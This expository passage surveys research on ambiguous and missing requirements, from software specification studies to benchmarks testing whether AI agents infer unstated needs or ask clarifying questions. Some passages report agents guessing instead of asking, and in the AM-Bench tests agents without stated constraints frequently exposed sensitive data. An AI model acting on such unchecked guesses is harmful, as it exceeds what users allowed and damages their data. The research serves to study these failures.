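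An early question works very well when the person who assigned the task knows what she wants but hasn't said it, because the question prompts her to say it. If she hasn't decided, she will probably answer anyway, since people seldom tell a colleague that they have no preference yet and would like to see the files first. She will say "delete them", and the assistant will reasonably treat this as a clear instruction and stop checking whether she is sure, when it would have been better off knowing that her intention was still unclear.

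The manager's reply sometimes suggests whether she has a complete intention. "Keep them all, the auditors wanted them last time" gives a reason based on past experience, and she would probably answer the same way if the question were reworded. "Whatever you think" could mean that she is indifferent or that she hasn't thought about it. The assistant can check by mentioning something that ought to matter to her if she isn't indifferent, such as the draft that explains the third-quarter revenue figure. Asking the same question twice in different words would be a stricter test, but few managers would tolerate that for long.

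When she hasn't decided, the assistant can help most by giving her what she needs to decide, which is another reason to send her a list of files instead of only a question. Asking later can also work where asking early failed, as long as nothing irreversible has happened in between. Once the folder is finished except for the drafts, she can see forty files called "Q3_final_v2" and work out what she thinks of them.

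## What unclear requirements do to software projects

Customers who commission software usually have to describe it before they can see any of it. The description, called a requirements specification, is a document written mostly in ordinary language that sets out what the system must do and within what limits. Developers build from it, testers check the result against it, and when a customer hires an outside firm, it often forms part of the contract. Many of its readers have never met the people whose wishes it records. Unlike an office assistant who remembers what the manager complained about last week, a programmer at a contractor may have little besides the text, the habits of the trade and the chance to ask. Software projects are therefore a good place to study how well strangers recover what somebody meant.

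### What stays ambiguous in context

Most sentences have a second reading if one looks hard enough, so a useful definition of ambiguity has to exclude readings that no informed reader would consider. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, call a requirement ambiguous if it has several interpretations even for a reader who knows its context. Their definition of context covers the rest of the document, the field the software will serve, and what developers know about software systems and how projects work. It excludes knowledge of the language and of the world in general, which they assume writers and readers share well enough. This context is wider than local context because it includes the conventions of at least two trades.

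The engineers Parnas, Asmis and Madey give the example of a requirement to shut off the pumps filling a tank if the water level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level varies continually, so a programmer has to decide whether the requirement refers to the mean, the median, the minimum or the root mean square (an average that gives extra weight to high values) over those four seconds. The software engineers noticed no ambiguity and assumed the minimum. In many other branches of engineering, the standard choice would have been the root mean square.

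Suppose waves make the level swing smoothly between 99 and 105 metres every three seconds. The mean, median and root mean square all stay above 100, so the pumps stop under any of those interpretations. But the level dips to 99 at least once in every four-second period, so under the engineers' interpretation the pumps keep running as long as the waves last.

A reader could not tell this from the grammar of the pump requirement. In one requirements document, researchers found 4 ambiguities that any attentive speaker of the language could have spotted and 54 that only someone who knew the project or its field could have. A list of words that often cause ambiguity would therefore have caught very few of them. Kamsties and colleagues also see little use in a checklist that only asks whether a requirement is ambiguous, because the main problem is that readers don't notice the ambiguity.

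Extra knowledge can also create ambiguity. "Generate a dial tone" has one meaning to a developer thinking of a single country, but an engineer who knows that national standards conflict will see several if the system is international. Another requirement states that lift doors never open at a floor unless the lift is stationary there. This may be a description of an existing mechanical lock or an instruction to the programmer to keep the doors shut. Only someone who knows that lifts can have such locks would think to ask which is meant.

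### A cancelled project with an unclear specification

Engineers often blame unclear requirements when projects fail. The most detailed check of that belief is *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (de Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010), which examines a data-processing system that took about 21 person-years to develop. The project used more than 40,000 hours against an estimate of 10,000 and was cancelled in May 2009, after independent testers had reported more than 100 blocking issues. The contractor firmly blamed ambiguous requirements for many of these.

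The specification was ambiguous. De Bruijn and Dekkers gave 102 of its 279 requirements to three experienced professionals who knew nothing about the project. The three spent two and a half days writing down what they took each requirement to mean, and then compared their answers. They agreed on 36 requirements and differed on 66, with two readings of 41 and three readings of 25. Two reviewers with a checklist of ambiguity types marked 82 as ambiguous, most often for vagueness. Alpino, a program that parses Dutch, found an average of 33 possible grammatical structures per requirement.

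Chantree and colleagues proposed a distinction in 2006 that helps explain why the program found so much more ambiguity than the people did. They called an ambiguity nocuous if readers interpret it differently, and innocuous if they all interpret it the same way. Most of the structures Alpino found were innocuous, because no human reader would have considered them.

Readers can also think a requirement is clear and still interpret it differently. The three professionals saw only one meaning in a request for an "overview of old and new values with difference percentages". De Bruijn and Dekkers noticed that the request doesn't specify which value to divide by. A rise from 80 to 100 is 25% of the old value but 20% of the new one, so two programmers who thought they agreed could calculate different percentages.

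De Bruijn and Dekkers analysed the causes of 40 of the 109 serious issues that related to requirements. They chose five because ambiguity seemed the probable cause, and the other 35 at random. They attributed an issue to ambiguity only if the software met the requirement on one valid reading, the testers had rejected it on another, and clearer wording would have prevented the dispute. They excluded cases in which the testers just preferred a different design.

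| Cause | Issues out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Incorrect implementation | 27 |
| Missing requirement | 5 |
| Feature existed but the testers didn't know about it | 3 |
| Nobody could reproduce the problem | 3 |
| Ambiguity | 1 |
| Request for a new feature | 1 |

The one ambiguous requirement asked for batch processing "within a reasonable time frame", and the contractor never learned what the customer would accept as reasonable. Speeding up the processing took about 550 hours, or roughly 2% of the overrun.

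De Bruijn and Dekkers rechecked 13 of the 27 incorrect implementations and could find no written requirement behind nine of them. In those nine cases, the testers had complained that something was missing, and the contractor had accepted the complaint as reasonable and called it a bug. Together with the five missing requirements, that makes at least 14 issues about things the customer had left out, compared with one about an ambiguous sentence.

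The case for general values relies on the idea that an unstated condition is safe to assume if people would say "of course" on hearing it. The contractor more or less did say that, yet the developers had not thought of these conditions while they were building. It is evidently easier to recognise a reasonable expectation than to anticipate one, although the contractor was trying to save a failing project and may also have been in no position to argue.

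The figure of one in 40 probably understates the effect of ambiguity. If a developer misread a vague requirement and later admitted the mistake, the error would appear in the table under incorrect implementation, and de Bruijn and Dekkers rechecked only about half of the cases in that category. The project's records also don't show how much of the 30,000-hour overrun was spent working out what the requirements meant.

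The contractor knew from the start that the specification was unclear. It held workshops with the customer, budgeted at 180 hours, and produced an elaborate design to settle the open points. De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that a specification with a good reputation could do more harm, because developers would have less reason to question it.

They also tested whether better wording would help by rewriting five requirements that both the panel and the checklist reviewers had found ambiguous. This took half a day and raised the average length from 25 words to 46. The panel then agreed on what four of the five meant. Making the fifth unambiguous would have meant specifying a particular solution, which the customer had not wanted to do. Nobody checked the new versions with the customer, so the panel may have agreed on a meaning the customer didn't intend.

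### Ambiguities that nobody noticed

*Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected* (Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues, 2013) found a similar result in a successful project, whose system had 205 requirements. According to Ribeiro (2016), *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, the study traced only three of 100 defects to ambiguity and estimated that all three would be cheap to repair.

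Ribeiro objects that both studies relied on random samples, which could easily miss a rare but very expensive misreading. If exactly one of the 109 serious issues on the cancelled project came from such a misreading, a random sample of 40 would miss it 63% of the time. De Bruijn and Dekkers lowered that risk by reading all 109 and picking out the suspicious ones, but this works only if the misreading left some trace in the issue report.

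Ribeiro therefore searched for the ambiguities that everyone was most likely to miss, and called them persistent. They come from constructions that people rarely question, such as a misplaced "only", a "this" that could refer to several things, or a plural subject. For example, "All departments submit a report" could mean one joint report or one from each department. Readers tend to settle on one meaning without noticing any other, so nobody raises the ambiguity in a meeting, and the sentence can pass through several inspections unchanged.

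In three specifications totaling 277 pages, Ribeiro found 18 persistent ambiguities that the surrounding text did not resolve. The projects' chief requirements engineers reviewed the four that Ribeiro had judged most likely to cause damage. They had not noticed any of the four, and they reported that in each case the whole team had read the sentence the same way and no harm had followed.

Ribeiro and Berry (2020) present *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications* as an attempt to disprove the two earlier studies. They conclude that a serious requirements process leads everyone to the same reading, whether or not they are aware of it. Four ambiguities are weak evidence for such a general conclusion. All three projects came from one company, whose engineers knew the business well, and the people in charge of the requirements were the ones who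 judged that nothing had gone wrong. Still, finding no damage where it was most likely is more reassuring than finding none in a random sample of the same size.

### Evidence of harm

Practitioners report much more trouble than these case studies suggest. The NaPiRE (Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering) survey collected answers from 228 companies in ten countries. Respondents most often complained of incomplete or hidden requirements, followed by poor communication between the project team and the customer. That ranking fits the cancelled project, where omissions caused more issues than ambiguity did. But the contractor on that project blamed ambiguity, so the problems people blame in a survey may not be the ones that caused the most trouble.

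Experiments test cause and effect more directly. In *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality* (2024), Frattini, Fucci and colleagues gave 25 people, 19 of them practitioners, four one-sentence requirements adapted from the specification for a Mars mission's data archive. One requirement had no deliberate fault, one used the passive voice, one contained an ambiguous pronoun, and one had both faults. For each requirement, the participants drew a domain model, a diagram of the things a system deals with and the links between them.

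A passive sentence is often underspecified because it omits who performs the action. An ambiguous pronoun has more than one possible meaning, as in "stored in a document database if it contains a CC license", where "it" could be the stored object or the database.

Frattini and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the diagrams and used it to estimate how often each fault would lead to more errors than the clean sentence and how often it would lead to fewer. In the remaining cases, both would lead to the same number of errors.

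| Fault in the sentence | Missing links: more / fewer | Wrong links: more / fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Passive voice | 45.0% / 25.0% | 11.5% / 10.5% |
| Ambiguous pronoun | 51.2% / 20.2% | 44.6% / 5.2% |
| Both | 49.4% / 22.2% | 31.5% / 6.9% |

Passive sentences made people somewhat more likely to leave a link out of a diagram, but hardly affected how often they drew a wrong one. Ambiguous pronouns increased both kinds of error. Wrong links are probably more dangerous because they look like finished work, while a colleague may notice a missing link.

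The experiment used only one sentence for each fault, so the sentence with the pronoun may have been harder than the others. The last row of the table supports that suspicion, since adding a second fault should not have reduced the number of wrong links. The participants also worked from single sentences and a short description of the system, without the rest of the specification or a customer to consult, so their errors show the effect of ambiguity before a project has had much chance to correct it.

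K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Requirements from the Crowd*, examined 50 feature requests from users of two open-source projects, the messaging app Signal and the social network Mastodon. They found defects in 34, of which 12 were ambiguous, 12 were incomplete and 10 were both. The developers asked for no clarification in 39 of the 50 discussions. Only 16 requests were free of defects, so the developers did not ask about at least 23 defective ones. In a companion study, *Demystifying Feature Requests* (2025), the same researchers found defects in 75 of 100 requests to the two projects, and 57 of the 100 were incomplete.

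Developers sometimes had good reason not to ask for clarification. They closed seven of the 50 requests as duplicates, four because the feature already existed, and three over privacy or legal concerns. A developer who is about to reject a duplicate doesn't need to know what a pronoun in it refers to. When developers did ask questions, they mostly wanted to know what the user was trying to achieve and whether it was feasible. K C and colleagues compared the requests with the discussions, not with the finished features, so their figures show how common unclear requests are but not how often developers built the wrong thing.

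### Context or conversation

The case studies don't show what kept ambiguity from doing more damage. De Bruijn and Dekkers largely credit the workshops. But the test team on their project worked from the original specification and had no contact with the developers, yet the two groups seldom disagreed about what a requirement meant. This suggests that background knowledge also helped them interpret the requirements the same way.

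In Ribeiro's projects, nobody had noticed the persistent ambiguities, so the teams can't have resolved them by discussing them. Ribeiro nevertheless credits the teams' continual discussion, which seems plausible if it worked indirectly. People who have talked for months about how a business operates will tend to read a new sentence about it the same way, because their earlier conversations have become part of the context.

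Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues reported a more direct comparison in *An Empirical Investigation of the Defect Detection Capabilities of Requirements Specification Languages*. They asked student teams at two German universities to turn a written description of the Tamagotchi, an electronic toy pet, into a precise model that a computer could mostly simulate. The description contained 38 known ambiguities. Teams in Kaiserslautern could send questions to its author, who played the customer, throughout the project. Teams in Munich had a timetable too tight to wait for answers, so they met the customer only at the end. The table gives averages for the three teams at each university whose models were detailed enough to analyse.

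| What happened to the 38 ambiguities | Kaiserslautern (could ask) | Munich (could not ask) |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved correctly without asking | 22.0 | 21.0 |
| Resolved correctly after asking | 5.3 | 0 |
| Misread | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Still ambiguous in the model | 3.3 | 3.0 |

Without help, both groups resolved more than half of the ambiguities correctly. Access to the customer raised the share resolved correctly from 55% to 72%, and almost all of the difference came from the five or so ambiguities that the Kaiserslautern teams cleared up by asking. They also seem to have chosen well which ones to ask about, since they made three correct choices for every wrong one among the ambiguities they settled themselves, compared with three for every two wrong ones among the Munich teams, who had to settle everything themselves.

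For each ambiguity that a Kaiserslautern team had needed to ask about, at least one Munich team found the correct meaning. All of those meanings could therefore be recovered, but often not by the team that had to build the model. Whether a meaning can be recovered depends on the reader as well as the text, and a customer who hires one team gets only that team's reading.

The comparison had only three teams on each side. Every Kaiserslautern team did better than every Munich team, but a split that complete would occur by chance one time in ten. The Munich teams' shortage of time may also have caused some of their mistakes, and each team used a different modelling language. The toy was simple and familiar, and Kamsties and colleagues expect silent assumptions to go wrong more often in complex systems.

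The Kaiserslautern teams reported 39% of the omissions in the description but only 14% of the ambiguities. Building a precise model exposes some omissions because the model can't run until somebody fills them in. But a team can choose one reading of an ambiguous sentence without noticing and keep building. The experiment counted only omissions that a reader could detect without knowing the field, and the expectations that surfaced so late on the cancelled project were probably harder to spot.

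Reviewers can still miss most of the ambiguities in a document when they search for them deliberately. In the experiments that Kamsties, Berry and Paech describe, a team of three reviewers who spent 4.5 hours on a document found 18% of its ambiguities with a general checklist and 25% with one tailored to the field. Kamsties, Berry and Paech don't think reviewers need to find every ambiguity, since developers interpret most of them correctly anyway. But a reviewer can't tell from a developer's confidence which interpretations are wrong.

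## How much missing information AI systems fill in correctly

To test how well language models fill in missing information, researchers remove a detail from a complete instruction and check whether the finished work still includes that detail. Reported success rates range from about 6% to more than 90%, largely because researchers chose which details to remove in such different ways.

### Requirements that models meet unasked

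Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied the standing instructions that developers write for products built on language models. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, describing products for an online shop and explaining code. Of the 60 requirements, 21 came from prompts that developers had published, 14 from asking a model what could go wrong, and 25 from having a model criticise the output of weaker models.

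Yang and colleagues tested how often GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 met requirements that the prompt left out. Each prompt stated ten of a task's twenty requirements, and the selection rotated so that every requirement was sometimes stated and sometimes missing. An automatic checker, whose judgments matched a human reviewer's 95.6% of the time, assessed the outputs. The researchers counted a missing requirement as guessed if at least 98% of a model's outputs met it anyway, which happened in 41.1% of cases. On average, leaving a requirement out lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points.

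The 98% threshold is high, which suits a travel company whose product will answer thousands of customers, some of whom need a visa. A person with a single request might be content with a model that meets the requirement nine times in ten, but this rule counts that model as having failed to guess the requirement. On two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning, models guessed only 25.1% of the missing requirements, yet their outputs met those requirements 59.5% of the time.

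| Kind of requirement | Number out of 60 | Guessed when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 5 | 70.7% |
| Content | 45 | 39.9% |
| Style | 10 | 32.0% |
| Applies to every output | 36 | 53.2% |
| Applies only in some cases | 24 | 22.9% |
| From developers' prompts | 21 | 65.2% |
| From brainstorming | 14 | 40.0% |
| From weaker models' mistakes | 25 | 21.5% |

The figure for format rests on five requirements, such as opening with a summary. The last row is low partly because its requirements were based on models' mistakes. The gap between requirements that always apply and those that sometimes apply is probably more informative. For example, a warning about bad weather matters only for some trips, so a model that never gives one will look fine on most requests. Only three of the 21 requirements from developers' prompts were conditional like this. Developers had mostly written down things the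 models would have done anyway.

Conditional requirements are also slow to come to light. Suppose a requirement is relevant to a fraction *r* of requests, the model breaks it in a fraction *v* of those, and the developer spots a fraction *d* of the violations. To have a probability *s* of finding the problem, the developer has to read

*N* = log(1 − *s*) / log(1 − *rvd*)

outputs. If *r* is 0.2, *v* is 0.5 and the developer misses nothing, a 95% chance of finding the problem takes 29 outputs. If the developer spots only half the violations, it takes 59.

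Listing every requirement in the prompt didn't work well either. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but when there were 19, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and Llama's to 79.7%. These models are old, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists.

### Habit or inference

When a model opens with a summary and the reader wanted one, the output doesn't show whether the model inferred this from the situation or opens everything with a summary, which would be closer to following a convention.

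Yang and colleagues favour the second explanation for format. Formatting requirements are nearly universal, so developers build them in during post-training, when they train a model to behave as an assistant. The effects of updates fit this account. Given the same prompts and tasks, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text. The new version might have been worse at inferring what readers want, but a changed habit is the simpler explanation. Across all the updates that Yang and colleagues tested, compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of missing requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones.

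*DevIntent* (2026) removed constraints from coding tasks and checked whether the programs that models wrote still met them. In one task, every program that passed the tests for the stated constraint failed a hidden requirement to return results in ascending order. Another task, factorising numbers, had the same hidden requirement, and every program met it because the standard method produces factors in that order. Evidently, the models did not infer in either task that the user wanted sorted results.

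Over 49 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the stated constraint in 5.7% of its programs. Among programs that passed the stated tests, it broke 167 of 497 hidden constraints, or 34%. The older GPT-4.1 did only slightly worse, breaking 37%. Both models therefore followed about two thirds of the constraints the researchers had removed.

To test whether a model can infer a need from the situation, researchers have to make the need depend on facts the model can't guess from what is typical. *AURA* (2026) does this with 100 questions in four simulated scenes. For example, someone who asks where a colleague is may want to know whether that colleague is free, which the agent can learn only by using a tool to look. An agent that took the questions literally scored 0.22 out of 1 for addressing the hidden need. An ordinary agent that could look around scored 0.73, and one that also tried to infer the person's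 intention scored 0.80. Every scene was designed to contain an answer, so the scores show that models can use local context when it contains what they need, but they don't measure how often real situations do.

### Constraints that an agent could have found

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested the same ability on 205 requests to a simulated iPhone. In one, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each can listen to a podcast through one earbud. Connecting the AirPods satisfies the literal request, but in stereo each listener may get only half the sound, and the phone's balance is also set well to the right. An agent that checks the audio settings can find both problems, switch to mono and centre the balance. It then has to restart the podcast, because switching to mono pauses it.

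The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of the scenarios and satisfied 72.7% of the individual criteria. The agents couldn't ask questions. To make the scenarios hard, a model kept adding timing constraints or verification steps until another model failed or the revisions reached a limit.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which agents met some criteria but missed others they could have discovered. Agents often acted on what they saw first without checking for problems such as a calendar conflict. They also switched on a feature but missed the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. More reasoning can't replace information an agent never looked up, and giving models more time to reason added only 1.4 points for GPT-5.2 and 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.5.

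Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5% and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter suspect that this skill depends more on what developers emphasise in training than on general ability.

### Removing details that a task depends on

Pu and colleagues at Scale AI removed details that the outcome was likely to depend on. Their method, LHAW, uses the benign, divergent and outcome-critical classes and adds a fourth for deletions that leave a different but valid task. They made 233 variants of 13 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm where agents do office work, and classified each variant by running Gemini 3 Flash on it several times.

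| Class | What happened over repeated runs | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run failed | 146 |
| Divergent | At least one run succeeded, but the end states differed | 54 |
| Benign | Every run reached the same successful end state | 15 |
| New task | Every run did the reduced job in the same way, which wasn't the original job | 18 |

It would be easy to read this table as showing that agents recover missing information 6% of the time, since 15 of the 233 variants were benign. But Pu and colleagues were looking for details that agents can't recover. They told a language model to pick out information whose removal would create "outcome-critical ambiguity", and to score each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality and for guessability. They then favoured pieces with a high value of

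priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of an output file, which the agent has no way to discover, scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 0.5, and anything with an obvious default scores 0. The model that rewrote the tasks also had instructions to ensure that an agent could plausibly assume a wrong value and fail. A random sample of what people leave out would contain far more details with obvious defaults.

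The benign class is also narrow. If one success counts as recovery, agents recovered the missing detail in 69 of 233 variants, or 30%. Gemini 3 Flash couldn't complete four of the 13 tasks even with full instructions, so its failures on variants of those tasks aren't evidence that the missing detail mattered.

Pu and colleagues also tried replacing details with vague phrases instead of deleting them. For example, they changed an instruction to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, with an exact colour code, to one to use "a specific shade of blue". Compared with deletion, the share of variants with at least one success fell from 29.6% to 19.2%, and the number of benign variants fell from 15 to five. They think vague phrases encourage confident wrong guesses, while a deletion is easier to notice.

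### What agents gain by asking

In their main comparison, Pu and colleagues gave agents a simulated user who knew the missing details. The comparison used 285 variants from TheAgentCompany and two other benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests the repair of real code. The table shows the results for MCP-Atlas, where a task counts as passed if at least one of three runs succeeds.

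| Model | Full instructions | Details missing | Missing, with a user to ask | Runs with a question | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

Pu and colleagues chose to make half of these variants outcome-critical, so we can infer little about ordinary work from the size of the drop in the second column. The third column is more interesting because the recovery is incomplete even though the user always had the answer. A model that reviewed the agents' questions judged many to be badly worded, usually because they combined several questions into one. It also judged that GPT-5.2 had misinterpreted the reply in 30% of the runs in which it asked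 a question. Pu and colleagues add that an early gap in information can cause further failures once an agent has started.

Gain per question is the rise in the pass rate, in percentage points, divided by the number of questions asked over all 300 runs. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 gained about the same, but Opus asked roughly 200 questions and GPT-5.2 nearly 500. An agent that seldom asks can score high on this measure even if its pass rate rises little. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest figure overall, 0.24, on TheAgentCompany, where it asked in only 18% of runs and gained 4.8 points.

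Agents also ask fewer questions when they are told the user is busy. Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions on MCP-Atlas and gained 16.7 points of partial credit when told that the user was a busy executive. It asked 266 and gained 25.6 points when told that a supervisor was present and waiting to help. The extra 142 questions added about 0.06 points each, compared with 0.13 for the first 124, so the agent seems to have had some ability to pick the most useful questions.

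On SWE-Bench Pro, one model could fill gaps that another could not, as with the student teams modelling the Tamagotchi. GPT-5.2 passed 69% of the variants alone and 91% when it could ask a user. Sonnet 4.5 passed 79% alone. When it could ask, it did so in only 11% of runs, and this did not raise its pass rate. On the outcome-critical variants, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded alone on 45% and GPT-5.2 on none.

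*TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, also starts from the observation that what a prompt implies depends partly on the reader's background knowledge. It treats an unstated requirement as ambiguous if more than half of the models that otherwise solve the task skip it. This rule is practical, but *TestJack* acknowledges that it can't distinguish a requirement nobody could have known from a clear one that most models ignored.

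### Research questions with something missing

All of these researchers chose what to leave out, whereas Wen and colleagues first looked at what users leave out. Their 203 reworded queries came from three junior researchers who used a research agent for two weeks. The agent searches the literature and writes a report with citations. Of the 176 queries that gained information, 45% had lacked a limit on scope (such as a period, place or population), 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer (such as the criteria for a comparison). Some lacked more than one. The three had chosen to reword all 203 queries after seeing an answer, so the figures describe what is missing when a first query disappoints and don't measure how many first queries were good enough.

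Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. A judge model scored each answer by how well it covered what the full question asked. Removing the scope or obscuring a technical term lowered the scores significantly for most agents and benchmarks. Removing preferences lowered them less, and often made no significant difference.

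Removing all three kinds of detail did not significantly change the share of cited documents that supported the agents' claims. A reader who checks the references of such a report will find them sound, and may not realise that the report answers a somewhat different question.

Some loss of coverage is unavoidable. If a question about home delivery of HIV drugs omits "during the COVID-19 pandemic", a good answer will also cover other years and have less room for the ones the user cared about. The agents' searches suggest how they filled the gap. Wen and colleagues traced each word of every search to the user's question, an earlier search, a retrieved document or none of these. When details were missing, fewer words came from the user, and in most cases more had no traceable source. The agents also retrieved more documents they hadn't seen before, but didn't take more of their search terms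 from them. They seem to have relied more on general knowledge from training than on finding out what the user meant, but this evidence is indirect, because an untraced word may be a harmless synonym.

The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that information was missing. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on, and in three of the four conditions those answers lost more quality than answers where they noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents tend to notice only the more serious gaps, which they are less likely to fill correctly with an assumption.

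### Omissions in everyday use

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations sampled from the Claude.ai website over two weeks in April and May 2026. A model, run through an Anthropic tool, answered fixed questions about each conversation. To protect privacy, Shao and colleagues worked from the grouped results and never read the conversations themselves.

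The model labeled 49.7% of the conversations as having friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. It attributed the friction to the user's omission alone in 18.8% of these conversations, and to an omission that the assistant then misinterpreted in 42.0%. Most of the rest came from the assistant's limits or fabrications. Omissions therefore contributed to friction in about 61% of these conversations, or 30% of all conversations.

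People's requests were also loosely worded. On a six-point specificity scale, the most common score was 2 and the average was 2.74, and even a request scoring 3 lacks key constraints. Yet about 70% of conversations showed no trouble that the model attributed to an omission. Perhaps the assistant usually guessed right, or users didn't mind how it filled the gaps. But the 70% would also include conversations where the user didn't notice an error, such as a wrong figure they copied into a report.

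The labels are approximate. Shao and colleagues adjusted the wording of each question on ten public conversations until the model agreed with them on all ten, which doesn't show how often it would agree on new ones. The sample also leaves out Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. An agent may take many more steps after a wrong guess before anyone checks its work, whereas a chat user sees the wrong guess in the next reply.

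The way users recovered from friction is consistent with missing information often being the problem. The friction led to something productive in 61.8% of cases where users corrected the assistant or supplied more material, and in 67.1% of cases where they asked questions to clear up a misunderstanding. Rewording a request without changing its substance was more often unproductive. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes the friction as often useful because it pushes people to clarify what they want. Some users may not have known what they wanted until they saw a first attempt.

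### Which omissions models recover

Pu and colleagues sorted the missing details by type. The results depend a lot on where the agent is working. The table shows how often Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without asking.

| What was missing | MCP-Atlas | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal | 34.6% | 64.3% |
| A constraint | 34.7% | 82.0% |
| An input, such as a file's location | 34.7% | 91.3% |
| Background knowledge | 75.0% | 91.7% |

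In the last row, Pu and colleagues use "context" to mean jargon, business rules and standard practice, which are closer to convention than to local context. Models recover these well in both settings, although the row includes only a dozen or so variants in each. On SWE-Bench Pro, the agent recovers nearly all missing inputs because it has the whole codebase and can search for a file that the instruction no longer names. It does much worse when part of the goal is missing, since it can't learn from the code everything the owner wants changed. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the MCP-Atlas variants included more outcome-critical ones.

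Searching helps less when it turns up several candidates. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five coding-agent set-ups on 69 families of server-administration tasks, varying how clearly the instruction identified its target. An unclear target was the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing. Similarly, the office assistant who finds two "reports" folders still can't tell which one is meant unless something like the file dates points to one.

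The type of omission also affects how agents fail. In the *AM-Bench* (2026) tests, agents whose instructions lacked a goal left the job unfinished but broke no rules in 80.0% of runs. A user who gets nothing back will at least know something went wrong. When the instructions lacked constraints, agents almost always took a final action but respected the missing constraints in only 4.7% of runs. Their most common violation was exposing sensitive data.

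When a constraint was ambiguous rather than absent, compliance rose to 46.6%. This seems to conflict with Pu and colleagues' finding that vague wording does more harm than deletion. An agent may treat a vague phrase like "the file" as if it identified a specific file, whereas even a vaguely worded rule shows that a rule exists. If so, an office manager who can't say exactly which records the auditors need would still do better to write "keep anything the auditors might want" than to omit the instruction.

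## Whether readers notice that something is missing

Relying on context is safe only if the reader can tell when it isn't enough. An assistant who is unsure what the manager wants done with her drafts can ask without doing harm, but one who mistakenly thinks they know may delete them. The manager could prevent this by adding a line if she suspected her message was unclear, but in experiments people are poor judges of whether others have understood them.

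### How well people think they are understood

Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly (2002), in *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness*, asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", while trying to convey one of two meanings. Each speaker then guessed which meaning the listener had understood. Speakers thought they had been understood 72% of the time, but listeners picked the intended meaning only 61% of the time (guessing would have given 50%). When listeners misunderstood, speakers still believed they had been understood in 46% of cases. For about 18% of all the sentences, therefore, the listener misunderstood and the speaker didn't suspect it.

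People misread tone more often in email than in speech, and they tend not to notice. In *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (2005), Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues had students send each other sincere and sarcastic statements on subjects like campus food. Senders expected the other person to recognise the tone about 78% of the time, whether they used email or their voice. Listeners recognised it 73% of the time, but email readers only 56%. The email readers thought they had got about 90% right.

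In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau, Keysar and colleagues (2022) had Mandarin speakers try to convey meanings in Chinese to Americans who knew no Chinese. The speakers knew that the Americans didn't speak the language but still overestimated how much they had understood. The Americans also overestimated their own understanding.

These experiments used deliberately hard-to-understand sentences with little context, so their rates of misunderstanding don't carry over to an office, where a colleague usually knows what a message is about. Senders in an office probably still overestimate how clear their messages are, because they already know what they mean.

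People may understand a simple sentence differently without noticing. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Louis Marti, Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge how similar animals and politicians were, and which features each had. They grouped the patterns of answers and estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings across the population. People also overestimated how many others shared their answers. Steven Piantadosi, one of the researchers, has also argued that ambiguity makes language efficient, which assumes that speaker and hearer have similar models of the world. Two people can disagree about whether penguins are noisy and never find out, because the disagreement has no practical effect. A disagreement about what counts as a "draft" can stay hidden too, until someone deletes a document that another person didn't consider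 a draft.

The two errors reinforce each other. The manager adds no detail because her message seems clear to her, and the assistant doesn't ask for any because only one reading came to mind.

### Counting the gaps that agents miss

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI agents notice gaps. It starts with 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could mostly solve. Specialists then created three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all. A necessary fact is missing in 42% of the gaps, a request has several readings in 36%, and two instructions conflict in 22%. For example, one database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick".

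The missing details are meant to be impossible to guess. The specialists weren't allowed to remove a detail with a common default, such as retrying a failed connection three times, and the researchers kept a task only if models that couldn't ask questions solved it at most 5% of the time. During the test, an agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague supplies the missing fact if a question targets one of the gaps, and otherwise always replies "irrelevant question".

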